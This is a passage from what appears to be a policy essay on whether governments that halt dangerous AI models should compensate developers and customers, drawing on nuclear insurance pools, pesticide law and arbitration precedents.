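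**An industry pool** would make developers, rather than taxpayers, fund compensation. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States. The operator of a large reactor site must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If damage from an accident exceeds that amount, every operator contributes up to roughly $158 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments. With more than 90 reactors, this makes over $15 billion available.

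The nuclear pool pays members of the public harmed by an accident, not operators whose plants the regulator shuts down. An AI pool for halted developers would therefore use the same funding method for a different purpose. Making rivals contribute has some logic, because they may gain the halted company's customers. Kaplow stresses that legal changes create winners as well as losers, and that governments should usually treat both in the same way. But if a company gained those customers because it had built a safer model, taxing its gain would weaken the incentive to build safer models.

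A pool would also be fragile with only a handful of frontier developers. If one order stopped them all, nobody would have the income to contribute. Members would share an interest in opposing halts, including justified ones, but they would also have a reason to check each other's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

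Any of these payments could carry **a penalty for hiding risks**, as in US pesticide law. The current statute, on GovInfo, denies payment to owners who knew of facts showing that their pesticide didn't qualify for registration and kept producing it without promptly telling the EPA. EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* says that until 1988 the agency had to reimburse holders of suspended and cancelled pesticides for their losses, up to the cost of the product. Since then, it has needed a specific grant of money from Congress before it can pay manufacturers.

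An AI law could deny payment to a developer that found a dangerous ability, kept selling the model and said nothing. A developer that reported the danger at once would keep its claim, which would encourage reporting. But if the rule depended only on what a developer knew, developers would have a reason not to look for dangers. The law should therefore also deny payment to a developer that skipped a required test, or that would have found the danger if it had tested for it.

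On balance, the best option is to compensate developers for wrongful and mistaken orders, with a cap, a penalty for concealment and a fast appeal. An innocent company wouldn't have to pay for the government's error, and developers would still be responsible for dangers they create. The main weakness is that officials might defend a bad order for longer to avoid admitting a mistake, so somebody else would have to decide whether the order was wrongful or mistaken.

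### Who should set the amount?

Writers on AI policy have said little about whether an emergency law should compensate developers. Musser is an exception, though he is mainly concerned with laws that make developers disclose trade secrets. He recommends that such laws let developers claim compensation without first suing in federal court, and points to the arbitration scheme for pesticide data that the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*.

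Under that scheme, a company could rely on a rival's safety data to register its own pesticide if it offered to pay for the data. If the two couldn't agree on a price, either could take the dispute to arbitration. The company could lose its registration if it refused to take part or to pay, and the data's owner lost its claim to payment if it refused to take part. The Court held that Monsanto had to use this process before suing the government for any remaining loss. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), the Court upheld the scheme even though judges could overturn an award only for fraud or similar misconduct.

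Musser sees two advantages in arbitration. Judges are less likely to strike down a whole statute if it offers a way to get compensation, and less likely to replace an arbitrator's figure with their own. The first advantage matters more for state laws like the one in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, because the Tucker Act already provides a remedy against the federal government. For halt orders, the main benefit would be speed, because suits in the Court of Federal Claims can take years.

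The comparison with pesticide data isn't exact. A rival paid for data it wanted to use, so the arbitrator could consider how much money the data had saved the rival. Nobody gains the use of a halted AI model, and the government would normally pay the compensation. An arbitrator, much like a court, would have to estimate lost sales, avoided costs and the effect of the danger on the model's value.

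The department that issued the order shouldn't decide on compensation, because it would be judging its own mistake. Masur and Nash favour an independent body for many decisions about relief from legal change. An AI law could use a panel of a judge, an accountant and a technical expert, all cleared to see secret evidence. The panel could protect the developer's trade secrets but publish the size of each award and the main reasons for it, since a secret payment would do little to discipline officials.

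Governments that want to control computing equipment may have to decide on payment before an emergency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would let governments buy AI chips or compensate owners who move them to fewer sites. Paying for chips is easier to justify than paying for a dangerous model, because chips have a market price and many safe uses. Payment might also reduce political opposition from chip owners.

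### Should customers get anything?

Customers have a fairer claim to compensation than developers, because they didn't create the model or choose its safeguards. A hospital that loses the software it uses to sort urgent cases may suffer more than the developer. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act has raised concerns about how businesses would keep operating. Compensating only the developer wouldn't solve this problem unless the law required the developer to pass some of the money on to customers.

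Under the pesticide statute, people who bought a banned pesticide for their own use can be paid without the special grant that manufacturers need. A shop that bought it for resale must first ask its supplier for the purchase price, unless the supplier gave written notice at the time of sale that it wouldn't reimburse buyers. The text on GovInfo limits government payments to the pesticide's market value just before the official notice. It also lets the agency give owners time to use up their stocks, which reduces the payment they can claim.

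An AI law could similarly make developers refund prepaid subscriptions for the days a model was off. If it were safe to wait, officials could also give hospitals and other essential users a few days to switch to another model. Both rules would be much cheaper than paying every business for lost sales, and customers would not have to prove what they would have earned.

Compensating customers in full would create the same problem as compensating developers in full. A bank that expected compensation would have less reason to keep a second supplier or train its staff to work without AI. Perez would instead require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as authorising payments or keeping water running. Public money could help small hospitals and water companies set up those backups before an emergency, which would protect patients and households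 more than compensation afterwards.
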